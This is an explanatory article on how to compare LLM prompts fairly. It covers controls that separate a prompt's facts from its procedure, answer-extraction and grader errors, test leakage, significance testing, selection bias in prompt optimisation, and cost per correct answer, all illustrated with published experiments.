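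A good experiment gives different results depending on which of the remaining candidate mechanisms is correct. For example, in one mechanism the catalyst must bind a second molecule of the raw material before the reaction can proceed. An agent can test for this by supplying very little raw material, which should slow the reaction sharply under that mechanism while it continues under some of the other mechanisms.

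The standard prompt gave general goals, such as keeping plausible mechanisms in mind and choosing informative experiments. The other prompt listed four steps: update the list of plausible mechanisms, identify how they differ, design an experiment that exposes the differences, and predict what each mechanism would produce. Each model worked on the same 200 reactions with both prompts. The table shows how often the true mechanism fitted the data best at the end.

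| Model | Standard prompt | Four explicit steps | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 57.0% | −4.0 (−12.0 to +3.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | 54.5% | −3.0 (−11.5 to +5.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% | 46.5% | −5.5 (−13.5 to +3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 46.5% | −0.5 (−9.5 to +8.0) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% | 51.3% | +4.5 (−4.0 to +13.6) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% | 39.5% | −4.0 (−12.0 to +4.0) |
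| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% | 37.6% | −4.1 (−13.2 to +4.6) |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.0% | −4.0 (−11.5 to +3.5) |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 41.0% | +1.5 (−6.5 to +9.5) |

Seven of the nine models did worse with the explicit steps, and the average score across all nine fell by 2.1 points. Every interval includes zero, so the test can't rule out a moderate gain or loss for any one model, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for most.

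The explicit steps did change what the models wrote. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the reasoning, and the researchers excluded each model's grades of its own work. Scores for predicting the outcomes of experiments rose for all nine models, while scores for designing experiments changed less and in both directions. The models evidently wrote the predictions that the prompt asked for without choosing clearly better experiments. A model may likewise fill in a checklist without using it.

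The two prompts may have been more alike than their descriptions suggest. A version of the standard prompt that omits the descriptions of the mechanisms lists three steps: identify plausible mechanisms, work out which experiment would best distinguish them, and propose it. It also warns against settling on one mechanism too early. If the full standard prompt has the same structure, the experiment compares a moderately detailed plan with a more detailed one, rather than a plan with no plan.

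Kuroki and colleagues used that shorter version to test what domain information adds. Without the descriptions, the two Gemini models had only numbers to identify the candidates, although they still received a score for each one after every experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, a much larger change than the four explicit steps caused in any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.5%, almost the same as before, perhaps because it could choose useful experiments from the scores alone. The value of domain facts can therefore also depend on the model, even when the facts describe the candidates it has to tell apart.

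## How can one tell which of two prompts is better?

To compare two prompts fairly, a researcher gives both to the same model, with the same questions, output limit and scoring rule, and checks whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. Finding out why a tailored prompt scores higher also requires testing its facts and its procedure separately. Skipping these steps can lead to large errors. In one case, a poor scoring rule alone made one prompt look 80 percentage points better than another that was slightly more accurate.

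### Separating the facts from the procedure

A tailored prompt for the bond question differs from "think step by step" in its facts, its procedure and its length. Testing five prompts with the same output limit can separate these differences:

| Prompt | Facts | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | "Let's think step by step." |
| Facts only | "This bond pays half its coupon every six months." | "Let's think step by step." |
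| Procedure only | None | "List each payment and its date, discount each one, then add the results." |
| Wrong field | Same sentence about the coupon | An equally long procedure for diagnosing a rash |
| Full | Same sentence about the coupon | The bond procedure |

The possible results have different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The full prompt does no better than the generic one | The tailored text doesn't improve accuracy on these questions |
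| Facts only matches the full prompt, and both beat the generic one | The facts produce the gain |
| Procedure only matches the full prompt, and both beat the generic one | The procedure produces the gain |
| Only the full prompt beats the generic one | The model needs both |
| The wrong-field prompt matches the full one, and both beat facts only | The length or format of a procedure helps, whatever its content |
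| The wrong-field prompt does worse than facts only | An irrelevant procedure distracts the model, so beating it proves little |

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) ran several of these controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill file for each of four kinds of data-science work, and nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks.

| Text added to the task | Tasks passed |
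|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Procedure | 67.5% |
| Procedure and examples | 68.5% |
| Procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Equally long skill about office supplies | 66.9% |

The full skill did about as well as the one about office supplies, so its content had no measurable benefit. The content sometimes conflicted with the task. In one case, the task was to fill in missing ages with the median, but the reference notes recommended copying the previous value, and the model followed the notes.

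Only 17 of the 56 tasks were of medium difficulty, where a prompt can make the most difference. Huang also didn't test a skill written by an expert, so it is unclear whether a good skill would have measurably improved results on these tasks.

Comparing a prompt with one that has irrelevant content can show that an apparent gain did not come from the prompt's relevant content. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a small model trained only on French seemed to gain 5 to 9 points on English tests when the prompt began with French–English vocabulary. Part of the gain came from a change in the answer template. When the template was kept the same, the vocabulary added 2.3 points and unrelated statements added 2.6.

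An average can also hide opposite effects. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) measured the effect of telling an agent to check names against the user's contacts before requesting payments. The average effect was close to zero (−0.03), but the instruction helped on tasks with shared expenses (+0.50) and hurt on tasks that needed only one app (−0.67).

### The same models and enough room to answer

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompts on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Direct prompting averaged 60.79% over all the models tested with it, but 48.27% on the eight non-reasoning models tested with every prompt. The first average is higher because it includes many reasoning models that were tested only with direct prompting.

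On those eight models, five prompts that asked for reasoning scored between 52.19% and 52.96%. They included the generic phrase, Plan-and-Solve and a request to think step by step as a reliability engineer. The differences among the five were small enough to be due to chance.

An equal output limit is fair only if it is high enough for the model to finish its reasoning under both prompts. In *Broken Chains* (2026), with half the usual number of tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when the limit cut its reasoning short and 53% when it wrote no reasoning. A low limit therefore penalizes whichever prompt produces longer answers. If a tailored prompt makes the model write three times as much, a fair test might also run the generic prompt three times and take a majority vote.

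### Finding the answer in the output

Researchers usually have a program pick out the final answer, and it can miss correct ones. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same GSM8K solutions in two ways. In one, a program searched for four hash signs followed by a number, as in the benchmark's own solutions. In the other, they asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

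| Worked examples in the prompt | Invalid answers, fixed pattern | Accuracy, fixed pattern | Accuracy, restated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 16.1% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

Accuracy measured with the fixed pattern is 78 points higher with sixteen examples than with one, mainly because the additional examples taught the model the answer format.

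The scoring method can change which prompt scores higher. With one worked example, adding a format instruction raised the fixed-pattern score from 3.0% to 83.3% but lowered the restated score from 86.9% to 83.4%. Tailored prompts often specify an answer format and generic ones often don't, so both prompts should include the same format instruction. It also helps to report invalid answers separately and to read a sample by hand, since a model may change its answer when it restates it.

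Agents' conversations can go ungraded in a similar way. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, reexamined a comparison on τ-bench's airline tasks, where a general-purpose agent program trailed a specialized one by 13 points. The grader had checked only 51% of the general-purpose program's conversations. The rest ended in a way that didn't trigger the grader and were counted as failures. When Liu graded all the conversations, the gap disappeared.

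### Sensitivity to wording

Scoring errors also account for much of the apparent effect of small changes in wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt, which differed in phrasing and in details such as whether the options were lettered or numbered. On ARC Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method and 0.5 points when another model judged the answers.

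Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Human raters checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each of several benchmarks. The verdict, right or wrong, was the same for all 12 versions on 86% of the ARC Challenge questions but on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

Some wordings cause failures. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), one instruction about the answer format made Qwen3-8B repeat the prompt's template in 43.8% of its outputs. A comparison should therefore test several wordings of each prompt, the same number for both, and report the average and spread.

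### Test questions in the prompt

A tailored prompt can contain questions from the test, a problem known as leakage. The official code for τ-bench included an agent that read worked examples of airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the file of examples contained tasks from the test. The researchers discovered this only when they used a language model to analyze the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. Princeton's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, records that the team removed the agent's results on December 8, 2025.

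If a prompt's examples include a solved test task, the model can copy the solution, so a high score isn't evidence that airline-specific examples help. This leakage usually favors the tailored prompt, because "Let's think step by step" can't contain a test question. Leakage can also be indirect, as when someone reads the model's mistakes on the test and adds instructions to prevent them. To avoid both kinds, the prompt's writer should work from separate questions, and someone should search the finished prompt for test material.

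### Could the difference be due to chance?

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with each of two prompts. It gets 156 right with prompt A and 162 with prompt B, a lead of three percentage points for B.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 146 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 16 | 28 |

The 174 questions on which both prompts succeed or both fail don't help to decide between them. On the other 26, B wins 16 and A wins 10. If neither prompt were better, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor A or B, like a coin flip. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 26 flips would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 10, in either direction:

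p = 2 × [C(26, 16) + C(26, 17) + … + C(26, 26)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.33

A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in three, so the three-point lead is little evidence that B is better. The prompts may still differ in quality, since an approximate 95% interval for the true difference runs from 2 points in A's favor to 8 in B's.

The totals alone aren't enough to calculate p. If the model had answered six questions correctly only with B and none only with A, the scores would still be 156 and 162, but p would be 0.03. With the original rate of disagreement, a researcher would need about 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference at the usual 5% threshold.

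Running each question several times, as Meincke and colleagues did, reduces the effect of random variation in the model's output. But 25 attempts at each of 200 questions don't count as 5,000 separate questions, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The researcher can instead take the majority result for each question and run the statistical test on those 200 results.

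Testing many pairs of prompts also makes false findings more likely. Even if there are no real differences, 40 tests at the 5% threshold will produce up to two false findings on average. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 18 with another. This difference was not statistically significant, with p = 0.38 before correction for 40 tests and p = 1 after.

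### Choosing the best of many wordings

A prompt's score on a limited set of questions depends partly on luck, so picking the highest score tends to pick a lucky prompt. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 100 questions. If their luck is independent, the best one will score about 78% on average. On 100 new questions, it will average 70% again. (Real wordings tend to succeed on the same questions, which makes the exaggeration smaller.)

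The comparison is also unfair if only one prompt gets this chance, as in the original test of Plan-and-Solve.

The remedy is to use a held-out set, meaning questions not used to write or choose the prompt. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, used 600 such questions to check GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and returns the version that scores best on a selection set. GEPA started from an already good prompt. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC) and sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77).

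| Task | Questions in the selection set | Gain on the selection set, in points | Gain on held-out questions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A larger selection set reduced the exaggeration but didn't lead to better prompts here. The held-out set has to be large too. In a related experiment, 64 held-out questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. If a researcher picks another prompt after seeing the held-out score, those questions have become part of the selection set.

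Some gains remain after this check. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt using 24 tasks and tested it on 500 others that shared no topics with them. The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 but too large to be explained by chance.

### Cost per correct answer

A longer prompt can be more accurate but use more tokens per correct answer, which is the average number of tokens per question divided by the accuracy. In the finance experiment with workflow diagrams, Qwen3-8B-Base used the equivalent of 2,570 input tokens per question with generic steps and was 72.6% accurate. With the full prompt, it used 4,790 and was 80.5% accurate. That makes about 3,540 tokens per correct answer with generic steps and 5,950 with the full prompt.

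The choice between the two depends more on how many extra tokens each additional correct answer takes. The full prompt uses 2,220 more tokens per question and yields 7.9 more correct answers per hundred questions, or about 28,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer. Those tokens may be worth using if a wrong answer leads to a bad investment, but wasteful if someone checks every answer anyway. Experts also spend time writing and updating the prompt, which matters less the more questions the prompt handles.

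A system that is usually wrong can still have the lowest cost per correct answer. On Princeton's airline leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash with high reasoning solved 14 of 50 tasks at 2 cents per solved task, while o4-mini with high reasoning solved 28 at 41 cents each. Published costs can also be wrong. The leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning at $149.98 for 26 solved tasks, or $5.77 each. Liu found that the software had counted its model calls twice, so each solved task actually cost $2.88.
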